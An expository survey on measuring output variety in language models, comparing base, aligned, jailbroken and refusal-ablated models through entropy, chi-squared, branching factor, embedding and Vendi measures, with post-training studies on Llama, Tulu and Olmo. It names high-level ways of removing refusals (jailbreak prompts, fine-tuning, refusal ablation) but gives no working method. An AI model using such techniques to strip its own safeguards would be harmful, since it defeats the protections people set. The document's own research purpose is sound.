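# Output Variety in Jailbroken and Aligned Language Models

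## What is a jailbroken model, and how is the variety of its answers measured?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train a neural network on a very large body of writing, then usually train it further to act as an assistant that follows instructions, keeps a steady tone and refuses certain requests, such as those for help building weapons. A jailbreak is an intervention that bypasses or removes those refusals. Some jailbreaks are just prompts. Others change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, so only people with a copy of the weights can use them.

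Several groups have found that assistants give less varied answers than the models they were trained from. This lends some support to the idea that a model without its refusals would also give more varied answers in general. But most of that work did not involve jailbroken models, and "varied" covers several properties that can change in opposite directions. This section therefore defines both terms, beginning with how a model produces an answer.

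### Sampling, post-training and refusal

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $N$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

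$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Because a language model samples each token at random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Variety is a property of the whole distribution of possible answers, so a single strange reply is not evidence of it.

Two settings change how tokens are drawn without changing the model. Temperature $T$ reshapes the probabilities, so that an option with probability $p_i$ gets a new probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. At $T=1$ nothing changes. Below 1, probability shifts toward the likelier options, and near 0 the model returns its top choice almost every time. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.9. Researchers choose different values for these settings. Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative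 Horizon*, sampled at temperature 1.0 with a threshold of 0.9. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 0.6 and 0.95 for every model to keep the comparison like for like, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1.0. A jailbroken model at temperature 1.0 will usually look more varied than an aligned one at 0.6, even if the two have identical weights.

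A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict ordinary text but has not yet been taught to act as an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. Olmo 3, the openly released model family that Karouzos and colleagues studied, goes through three fairly typical stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

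Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline or deflect harmful requests. Developers can run it as a separate stage or build it into other stages, by mixing refusals into the example answers or using preference pairs in which the refusal is the preferred answer. In the literature, "aligned" usually means "post-trained". Yang and Holtzman, for example, apply the word to any model that has had instruction tuning and the stages after it. When such studies compare a base model with an aligned one, safety training is one of many differences between the two.

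### Four models that people call unaligned

At least four different things go by the name of an unaligned or uncensored model, and only one of them is a base model.

| Model | What it keeps | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The range of styles and continuations learned in pretraining | All post-training: instruction-following, assistant style and refusals |
| Aligned model under a jailbreak prompt | Every weight, and with them all the effects of post-training, including refusals in other conversations | Refusals, for as long as the prompt works |
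| Model fine-tuned until it stops refusing | Most of the assistant's skills and style, as altered by the new training data | Refusals, and whatever else the new data overwrote |
| Refusal-ablated model | The rest of post-training, so far as the edit is clean | Refusals, and anything the edit disturbed by accident |

The last three rows each describe an aligned model with one behaviour, refusal, removed, which is a much smaller change than undoing post-training. If assistants are repetitive because raters rewarded a certain pleasant kind of prose, a jailbreak leaves that cause in place, and there is no reason to expect the base model's variety to return. If they are repetitive because avoiding risky content narrows all their answers, removing refusals could make those answers more varied. The gap in variety between base and aligned models is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot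 show which is correct.

Each of the three also brings a complication. A jailbreak prompt adds text to the conversation, and because the model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, the prompt may widen or narrow the range of answers apart from its effect on refusal. A few words may be enough to do this. Yang and Holtzman found that base models, with their weights unchanged, became predictable faster when their answers began with phrases typical of aligned models. Fine-tuning adds new data, which may be broad or narrow. In Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that the breadth of the fine-tuning data correlated with how much variety a model lost at that stage, so a model retrained on a narrow set of compliant answers could end up less varied than the aligned model it came from.

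Refusal ablation avoids both difficulties because it requires no change to the prompts and no new examples. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly compared each of three models with public weights to a refusal-ablated version of the same model. They describe the edit as "alignment-removal", which overstates its scope, because the edit targets refusal and is not meant to undo the instruction-following or style that came from the rest of post-training.

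### A random integer from 0 to 10

The simplest test of variety is to ask for a random number. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) asked models to pick an integer uniformly at random from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid replies from each. All eleven answers are equally good, so differences in quality don't affect the result. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to pick.

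Take two imaginary models. One returns each integer with probability 1/11. The other returns 7 with probability 0.80 and each of the other ten integers with probability 0.02. Entropy expresses how spread out each distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The uniform model has an entropy of $\log 11 \approx 2.40$ nats. For the other model the sum is $0.80 \times 0.223 + 10 \times 0.02 \times 3.912$, or about 0.96 nats. Few people have an intuition for nats, so it helps to take the exponential:

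$$D = e^{H}$$

This is the effective number of answers, the number of equally likely answers that would be as hard to predict as the model's own. It is 11 for the uniform model and about 2.6 for the model that favours 7. With enough samples, the second model still gives all 11 answers, but it gives the others so rarely that it is about as predictable as a model choosing evenly among two or three.

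West and Potts instead reported Pearson's chi-squared, which measures distance from a target distribution. With $k$ possible answers and a uniform target it is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(p_i - 1/k)^2}{1/k}$$

The uniform model scores 0 and the model that favours 7 scores 6.08. Many statistical tests use counts instead of probabilities, which multiplies the value by the number of draws. With 1,500 draws, the second model would score roughly 9,100, compared with about 10 for a fair process. Values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same version and, when that version uses counts, the same number of draws.

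The third number one can compute here comes from survey research, where the answers lie on a numerical scale and the target is a human population. The variance ratio, in the form that Ku and colleagues use, is

$$VR = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pred}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{pred}}$ is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ that of the real ones. (It is a ratio of standard deviations, in spite of its name.) A value below 1 means that the simulated respondents differ from each other less than people do. Treating the uniform distribution as the truth, the model that favours 7 has a ratio of 0.54.

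A third imaginary model, which returns 0 half the time and 10 the other half, shows how far these numbers can disagree.

| Imaginary model | Entropy (nats) | Effective answers | Chi-squared from uniform | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 0 to 10 | 2.40 | 11 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7 at 0.80, each other integer at 0.02 | 0.96 | 2.6 | 6.08 | 0.54 |
| 0 and 10 at 0.50 each | 0.69 | 2.0 | 4.50 | 1.58 |

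The model with two answers is the least varied of the three by effective number. Chi-squared places it closer to uniform than the model that favours 7, because squaring gives great weight to a single dominant answer. The ratio of standard deviations ranks it as the most varied, above even a perfectly random process, because its two answers are at opposite ends of the scale. All three figures are correct, but they measure different features, so a claim that a jailbreak "increased diversity" means little unless the reader knows which feature increased.

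Entropy and the effective number depend only on the probabilities, and would not change if the eleven integers were eleven spellings of one word. Chi-squared needs a target distribution, which exists for dice and random integers but hardly for essays. It also does not depend on the order of the answers. When West and Potts asked for ten random integers in a row, aligned models seldom repeated one. A sequence without repeats covers more of the range, which brings the overall frequencies closer to uniform. Ten independent draws, however, contain fewer than seven distinct integers on average, and the most common outcome is three repeats. A model that avoids repeats can therefore improve its chi-squared score while making its next number easier to guess.

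Significance tests can show that a model's answers are not uniform, but not how far from uniform they are. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) ran a chi-squared test on numbers from six models. The highest p-value, which is the chance that a uniform process would produce results at least as uneven, was about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. This rules out uniformity for all six models, but with enough draws even a slight bias would produce a p-value that small.

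The variance ratio is a limited measure of variety in jailbroken models because it captures spread across prompts. In the survey work of Ku and colleagues, each simulated respondent has its own prompt, containing a demographic profile and a real person's earlier answers. A model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt could therefore still show a wide spread. Low ratios also occur in models that have had no post-training. On the same survey, a random forest, a standard statistical method with no language training, averaged 0.72, and a logistic regression that used only demographic information scored 0.38. Predictors with little information tend to guess near the middle or near the most common answer, so their guesses vary little even without refusal training.

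Temperature and truncation change all of these figures. At temperature 2, the model that favours 7 returns it only 39% of the time, and its effective number rises from 2.6 to about 8. At temperature 0.5, the effective number falls to 1.05. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps only 7 and five other integers, which gives an effective number of 1.7. Raising the temperature does not always add much variety, though. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest evenly among the other integers, temperature 2 lowers the probability of 7 only to 0.91. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* describes real models like this, whose "random" choices stayed highly predictable even at high temperatures.

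Refusals themselves distort the count on harmful prompts. Let $\rho$ be the share of replies that are refusals. If refusals and compliant answers never coincide, the total entropy splits into

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho\, H_{\text{refusals}} + (1-\rho)\, H_{\text{compliant}}$$

where $h(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$ is the uncertainty over whether the model refuses. Imagine a model that refuses half the time in one fixed sentence and otherwise gives one fixed answer. It has two effective answers, and a jailbreak that removes the refusal leaves it with one. Now imagine a model that always refuses in the same sentence. It has one effective answer, so any variation at all after a jailbreak registers as a gain. In neither case has the range of compliant answers changed in any interesting way. Prompts that neither model refuses make for a cleaner comparison.

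### Longer answers and the branching factor

For an integer one can list every answer. For a paragraph one cannot, since the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length. Yang and Holtzman get round this by asking how many plausible next tokens a model has, on average, at each step. Their branching factor is the effective number again, taken per token:

$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\, H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

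Here $H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)$ is the entropy of the whole $N$-token answer. A branching factor of 1 means every next token is certain, while a value of 12 means each step is about as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

For short answers they compute the entropy at each position from the model's own probabilities and average it over several samples. For long ones they draw $M$ answers and use the probability that the model assigned to each. Let $s_i$ be the negative log-probability of answer $y_i$ divided by its length $N_i$ in tokens. The branching factor is then roughly the exponential of the mean of these values:

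$$s_i = \frac{-\log \tilde P(y_i \mid x)}{N_i}, \qquad B(x) \approx e^{(s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_M)/M}$$

The shortcut relies on the asymptotic equipartition property, a result from information theory. It says that the negative log-probability per token of a long output is usually close to the source's average entropy per token. Yang and Holtzman proved a version that applies even when the source's behavior changes over the course of an output, as a language model's does. They also checked it on an aligned Llama model, where the differences between samples shrank quickly within the first 50 tokens, and 50 samples per prompt were enough for their estimates.

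The tilde in the formula marks the probabilities that remain after truncation. The branching factor therefore leaves out the unlikely tokens that the sampling settings discard, so it does not capture rare answers. In most of the paper's tests, it also fell as the answer went on, so a two-sentence refusal and a two-page reply have different average branching factors because of their length alone.

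A more serious difficulty is that the branching factor counts token sequences, many of which may make the same point in slightly different words. Yang and Holtzman report a branching factor of about 1.2 for aligned models. At 1.2, an answer of 100 tokens still has $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, effective continuations.

### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording directly. BLEU is a score from machine translation for how many short runs of words a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each of $n$ answers in turn, scores it against all the others, and averages:

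$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}\left(y_i, \{y_j : j \neq i\}\right)$$

$$\text{BLEU} = b \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\log q_m\right)$$

In the usual version, $q_m$ is the share of runs of $m$ words in the answer that also occur in the references, and $b$ is a penalty for answers that are too short. A high Self-BLEU means that the answers resemble each other, so a low value counts as variety. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) lists Self-BLEU among the measures that capture only surface variation. For example, "the mayor resigned on Monday" and "the head of the city stepped down at the start of the week" report the same event but share very little wording, while "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" disagree but share nearly all their wording. Karouzos and colleagues found that in post-trained models,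 variety of wording often held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell.

To get at meaning, researchers pass each answer through a separate network that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The mean embedding distance is then the average distance over all pairs of answers:

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right)$$

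where $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$ and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It is easy to compute and widely used. It is also a poor guide to how many different answers there are. Consider sixteen answers, of which eight are identical copies of one text and eight are identical copies of another, with the two texts at right angles. The mean distance is 0.53. Now consider sixteen answers that all differ, with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair. The mean distance is 0.50, slightly lower, although there are sixteen distinct answers where before there were two.

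The Vendi score handles this case better. Friedman and Dieng, in *The Vendi Score* (2022), took from ecology the idea of diversity as the exponential of entropy, which is the effective number once more, and adapted it to items that resemble each other to varying degrees. One first fills a table $K$ with the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1 for identical answers. One then divides by $n$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, and applies the entropy formula to those:

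$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \log\lambda_i\right)$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and are treated as probabilities. Each is roughly the share of the sample that lies along one independent direction of difference. The score ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to $n$, when $n$ answers have nothing in common. Two different answers with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.2 answers. The score for the random integer equals the plain effective number, 11 or 2.6, if the similarity is 1 for equal integers and 0 for different ones and the draws follow the stated probabilities. The two sets of sixteen answers just described score 2.0 and 7.1.

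*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the idea to a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give common items. This difference in weighting explains the disagreement in the table of integers. The order 2 number is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, and it ranks models exactly as chi-squared does. It gives 1.6 effective answers for the model that favours 7 and 2.0 for the model that returns 0 or 10, whereas ordinary entropy ranks them the other way round. Lower orders are better for measuring rare answers, and higher orders are better for checking whether one answer dominates.

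Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures. They followed an older analysis that divides diversity into variety (how many categories are present), balance (how evenly the items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). The effective number responds to the first two and ignores the third. For each component, they built sequences of five datasets of 10,000 items in which only that component changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. They did this with both artificial data and sentences from English Wikipedia. No measure responded to one component alone. Mean embedding distance did well on the artificial data, but its average correlation with the correct order fell by roughly half on real sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. A measure called graph entropy did best overall, and the standard Vendi score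 was their next general recommendation.

The results still depend heavily on the network that makes the embeddings. Mean distance detected both variety and balance poorly with one network, but reasonably well with another built for a similar purpose. Predictably, an embedding built to capture style missed differences in meaning. The Wikipedia test also used single sentences, so its rankings may not carry over to paragraphs written by a chatbot. And two answers can be far apart in embedding space while taking the same side. Karouzos and colleagues make this point about contested questions, where a model's answers could keep a wide statistical spread but lose a whole point of view.

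### Random, exploratory and surprising

These measures make it possible to separate three claims about jailbroken models that ordinary talk runs together.

A model is more random if its answers are more spread out, whatever their quality. Entropy, the effective number and the branching factor all measure this. A model is more exploratory if it spreads over more valid answers. The two are the same when a model is asked for a random integer, because every integer in the range is equally valid. But a model asked for the capital of France can only become more random, not more exploratory, because there is one valid answer and any others are mistakes.

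Surprise is a matter of comparison. An answer is surprising if the aligned model would seldom have given it, and one can measure this as $-\log P_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)$. Suppose the aligned model is the one that favours 7, and suppose that after a jailbreak the model returns 3 every time. Its entropy is 0. It is neither random nor exploratory, and it is in fact more rigid than before. Yet each answer has a surprise of 3.91 nats, against 0.22 for a 7. Averaged over the answers of a jailbroken model with distribution $Q$, surprise has two parts:

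$$-\sum_y Q(y)\log P(y) = H(Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

The first part is the jailbroken model's own entropy. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its distribution has moved from the aligned model's distribution $P$. A jailbroken model that returned all eleven integers equally often would score 3.58 nats on average, less than the model that always returns 3. A reader who is surprised by a jailbroken model's replies can therefore tell that the distribution has changed, but would need to sample repeatedly to find out whether the replies are also more varied.

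Randomness and exploration are harder to tell apart in practice, because the measures of spread take no account of whether an answer is any good. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, address this for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Let $r(y)$ be 1 if an answer to prompt $x$ passes the check and 0 if it does not. Effective entropy counts only the answers that pass:

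$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_y r(y)\, P(y \mid x)\log P(y \mid x)$$

They argue that ordinary entropy misleads here because there are vastly more wrong answers than right ones, so probability spread at random will mostly go to errors. In a comparison that supports this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with two existing methods. The first rewards entropy directly, and the second reduces the influence of uncertain tokens on training. After about 150 steps, the second method's token entropy, the usual measure, rose sharply. But its effective entropy stayed below the first method's and its success rates levelled off or declined, so the added variety had gone largely into wrong answers.

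The result comes from mathematics training and involved no jailbreak, so it establishes that the two quantities can part company without showing that they do so in jailbroken models. Effective entropy also has a defect of its own, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge. With $Z$ for the total probability of valid answers, it equals

$$H_{\text{eff}} = Z\, H(P_{\text{valid}}) - Z\log Z$$

where $P_{\text{valid}}$ is the distribution among valid answers only. It therefore mixes how often the model is right with how varied its right answers are. A model that always returns 7 when asked for an integer has an effective entropy of 0. If it returns 7 half the time and otherwise one of a thousand equally likely strings of nonsense, its ordinary entropy jumps to 4.15 nats, or 63 effective answers. Its effective entropy rises as well, to 0.35, although 7 is still the only valid answer it ever gives.

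The remedy is to fix the number of correct answers and measure the variety among them. Fu and colleagues took eight correct solutions per training method on each of 441 problems for which both methods had produced at least that many. They grouped the solutions by strategy using embeddings, and found an effective number of strategies of 1.97 for the standard method and 2.24 for the one that rewards effective entropy. Two annotators had labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, and the automatic grouping agreed reasonably well with their labels on held-out pairs. Karouzos and colleagues use a simpler version. They compute the mean embedding distance over all sixteen answers to a prompt, then over only the correct ones, and attribute the difference to variety among errors.

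These measures all need a way to check whether an answer is valid, and most requests people make to a chatbot have none. A request for a story, for example, has no correct answer. A jailbroken model may comply with a harmful request but give a useless reply, so counting every reply that isn't a refusal will include a lot of filler. Before researchers can call such a model exploratory, they have to decide what counts as a valid answer, and a looser standard will generally raise the amount of exploration they measure.

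## How much variety does post-training remove?

Estimates of how much variety is lost range from almost nothing to about 90%, depending on the task, the measure and the sampling temperature. Karouzos and colleagues credit *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) with an early finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's answers more alike, both for one prompt and across prompts. More recent studies trace the loss to particular stages of training and examine how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Their figures cover all of post-training, not just safety training.

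### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts compared the base models of Meta's Llama 3.1, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights, with four post-trained versions. Three come from successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly published recipe: supervised fine-tuning alone, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation, and the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's Instruct model.

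West and Potts tested whether a higher temperature would correct the smaller aligned models' habit of answering 7 when asked for a random integer. They tried five temperatures from 1.0 to 3.0 on each aligned model and used the lowest one that gave its next token at least as much entropy as the base model's. Every aligned model was still further from uniform, by chi-squared, than the base model. West and Potts infer that the added entropy pushed probability onto tokens that were not valid answers and did little to increase variety among the valid ones.

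In runs of ten integers, Tulu's base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning showed little pattern in which integer came at which position. After preference optimisation, the choice of integer depended heavily on position, as it did in Meta's Instruct model.

The models also played rock-paper-scissors and hide and seek, where a predictable player loses points. The opponent predicted each move from the model's next-token probabilities. Against this opponent, a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often breaks even on average. A player who chooses rock 80% of the time and the other moves 10% each loses an average of 0.7 points a round, because the opponent plays paper, wins 80% of the rounds and loses 10%. Base models did better than aligned ones at both games, and in some game states an aligned model's next move was almost certain. West and Potts point out that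 this predictability may be good for safety, since a model mostly needs unpredictable strategies in competitive and possibly deceptive situations.

Three of the larger models (the base model, Instruct and the full Tulu) each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, which were coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. Paid annotators made 720 pairwise comparisons of the poems, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but the one judged most pleasant on none. The annotators' favourite poem came from the base model on one topic, Instruct on one and Tulu on two. In the preference rankings, the base model's poems had a median rank between tenth and eleventh out of 15.

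If the three models were equally original, the base model would have about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests. But the contests rewarded the best of five poems, so a model whose poems varied widely had an advantage even if its typical poem was ordinary. The printed poems suggest that the base model's output varies much more than the Instruct model's. All five of the Instruct model's poems about sleep begin with the word "softly", and three of its five about coffee share a first line. The base model's ten poems on those topics all have different first lines.

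West and Potts also suggest that annotators' preferences are a possible cause. Overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Developers use such preferences in post-training, so a mild taste for pleasant writing could steer a model away from unusual writing. This effect would be unrelated to refusals, but the correlation is modest and four topics are too few to establish it.

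### From twelve plausible tokens to about one

At a temperature of 1.0, the base version of Llama 3 70B had an average branching factor of about 12, while the aligned version had an average of about 1.2. These figures come from Yang and Holtzman, who compared base and aligned models of two sizes from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on exam questions, news writing, stories and other tasks, using prompts with different amounts of detail. For each variable, they calculated the average change in branching factor when only that variable changed. Post-training affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the prompt did.

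Sampling settings have little effect on an aligned model because it has few plausible tokens at each step. Yang and Holtzman tested this on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. When they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and removed the nucleus threshold of 0.9, the base model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the aligned model's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Much of the base model's added variety evidently consisted of wrong answers.

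The tenfold gap nearly disappeared on the same exam questions at the tighter setting, where the branching factor was 1.31 for the base model and 1.28 for the aligned one. These prompts included worked examples and each question had one right answer, which leaves any model little room to vary its answers, and the lower temperature narrowed the base model's output further. The base model's accuracy on single attempts still varied more across repeated trials, with a standard deviation of 27.8, against 16.4 for the aligned model.

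Small differences per token also compound. Over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.31 gives about ten times as many effective continuations as one of 1.28, and a branching factor of 12 gives $10^{100}$ times as many as one of 1.2. The loss therefore looks far larger when measured per answer than per token.

### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues could measure the effect of each post-training stage because the developers of Olmo 3 published the model after every stage. They studied three lines of models trained from the same base model, which has 7 billion weights. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer, and those in the Instruct line answer directly. Models in the RL-Zero line were trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they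 drew 16 answers, removed any written-out reasoning, and computed the mean embedding distance. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's figure.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

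Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened during supervised fine-tuning, which used about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models. The Instruct line is harder to interpret because its developers started it from the Think model that had already completed this stage, so it began at 38% of the base level of variety. Training it on answers from a wider range of sources raised this to 62%, and preference optimisation then lowered it by 23 points. Preference optimisation lowered the Think line's variety by only 4 points, probably because so little was left to remove. The two lines ended up close together, and over the whole process the effective number of different answers per prompt fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

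The amount of variety lost differs greatly between tasks. The Think line lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, where a good answer arguably includes a range of views.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the narrowing. When they made the Think models skip their reasoning, accuracy fell by 18% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K and by 32% on a set of harder geometry problems. Variety stayed about the same, with small gains on story writing and on instructions about format. The narrowing was already in the models' weights, and removing the reasoning step did not undo it.

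The RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of the base model's variety largely because they were still much like the base model. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, close to the base model's 56%, while the Think model solved 93%. A judge model also rated their stories about level with the base model's. The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88%. But when the developers applied reinforcement learning to the Instruct model, after the other two stages, that step alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

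### Errors removed and answers lost

A base model that gets half its problems wrong will produce many different wrong answers, and nobody should regret losing those. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this benefit from real narrowing. If $\Delta D_{\text{all}}$ is the drop in mean embedding distance over all answers and $\Delta D_{\text{correct}}$ the drop over correct ones, the share of the loss that reflects real narrowing is

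$$\frac{\Delta D_{\text{correct}}}{\Delta D_{\text{all}}}$$

It was 83% for instructions about format, between 57% and 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of short programming problems, and less than 10% for another. However, a general-purpose embedding may miss differences between programs. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the code itself and found that the Think model's correct programs were much more alike than the base model's.

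The base model's correct answers often varied little to begin with. It gave eight or nine correct answers to a typical GSM8K problem, with an effective number of 1.7 different ones. The final Think and Instruct models had an effective number between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. They gave about 15 correct answers out of 16 on GSM8K, and a larger set of correct answers has more chances to include a different one, so this comparison probably understates the narrowing a little.

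The lost variety had some practical value. People often improve a model's accuracy by sampling several answers and taking the most common one, which helps only if the model's errors differ between attempts. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and it gained 15% from taking the most common answer, compared with 7% for the Think model.

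This method cannot divide up the loss of variety in stories, because stories have no correct answers. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. The judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. If the judge is right about quality, post-training made the stories better as well as less varied.

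### Narrow paths already in the base model

Post-training could make answers more alike by teaching the model something new or by steering it toward continuations it could already produce. Yang and Holtzman tested the second idea by giving a base model openings typical of an aligned one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model supplied a single word, and the base model continued. Most of these insertions came early in the answer. With them, the branching factor fell faster than when the base model wrote alone.

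Yang and Holtzman conclude that the base model already has continuations with little variety, and that post-training mainly steers it into them through stylistic openings such as "Sure". Their experiment shows that such continuations exist and that a few words can lead to them. It gives weaker evidence that post-training mainly works this way, because post-training may also make the continuations themselves less varied. The method also inserts words where the base model is least certain, so some of the drop in variety may come from removing its most open choices. If the conclusion is right, a jailbroken model that still opens its answers like an assistant will still produce answers with little variety, regardless of which topics it will discuss.

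In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) give a more detailed account of where the surviving answers come from. They used 15 tasks with a limited set of valid answers, such as naming a digit, rolling a die or picking a prime number below 50. For each task they began the model's reply with one of 100 phrases, some formal and some silly, and collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase. They did this at every stage of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3.

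In the base models, the phrase made a great difference. One phrase led to a distribution with a peak at 7, another to one with a peak at 1. After supervised fine-tuning the distributions were nearly identical whatever the phrase, and they closely resembled one that the base model had already produced for a particular phrase. Samanta and colleagues call this the seed distribution, by analogy with a liquid that freezes around a seed crystal. They identify it as the base distribution with the smallest average distance from the fine-tuned ones, where distance is the mean squared difference between the probabilities of each answer. They then compute

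$$r_d = \frac{\max_{x \in X_{\text{SFT}}} \text{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}}, x)}{\max_{x \in X_{\text{base}}} \text{MSE}(x_{\text{seed}}, x)}$$

The ratio divides the distance from the seed to the furthest fine-tuned distribution by the distance from the seed to the furthest base distribution. Suppose the seed gives 7 half the time and splits the rest evenly among the other nine digits. A base distribution that favours 1 to the same degree is 0.040 from the seed, and a fine-tuned distribution that gives 7 on 60% of tries is 0.001 from it. If these are the furthest on each side, the ratio is about 0.03. Samanta and colleagues found that the ratio dropped sharply at supervised fine-tuning in both model families.

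The later stages then concentrated more probability on the seed's main answers. Samanta and colleagues took the smallest set of answers that covered 90% of the seed's probability and measured how much of each later model's probability fell on that set. By the end of post-training, this share was 1.43 times the base model's for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tulu 3. The base model preferred 7 after some phrases, and by the end of post-training this preference was stronger and appeared after all of them. Probability did not concentrate in this way for random integers from 1 to 500.

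The evidence for convergence is stronger than the evidence for its origin. The method picks the seed from 100 candidates for its closeness to the fine-tuned model, so we should expect some resemblance. Measuring how close the best of 100 candidates comes to an arbitrary distribution would be a useful check. Samanta and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that a seed from one family's base model also predicted where the other family would converge. The two families may have learned from similar text, in which people favour the same "random" numbers, but the preference would still be in the base model.

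This experiment measures a loss of variety across different phrasings of a request. A base model could be as predictable as an aligned one after any single phrasing and still count as highly varied, because each phrasing produces different output. Sampling one fixed prompt many times might therefore show a much smaller loss than repeatedly rewording the request.

### Simulating divided opinion

When people disagree about a question, a model that always gives the most popular answer misrepresents them. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, assembled 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and gambles. A model has to predict what share of a group chose each option. Its score compares the prediction $Q$ with the human distribution $P$ and a uniform guess $U$:

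$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In practice, Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over the dataset, because the original denominator would be zero if people divided evenly.

One study compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed on the answers. On questions with strong agreement, tuning raised the score by as much as 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942, and reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that every option was equally popular. Above that level, the base models scored higher.

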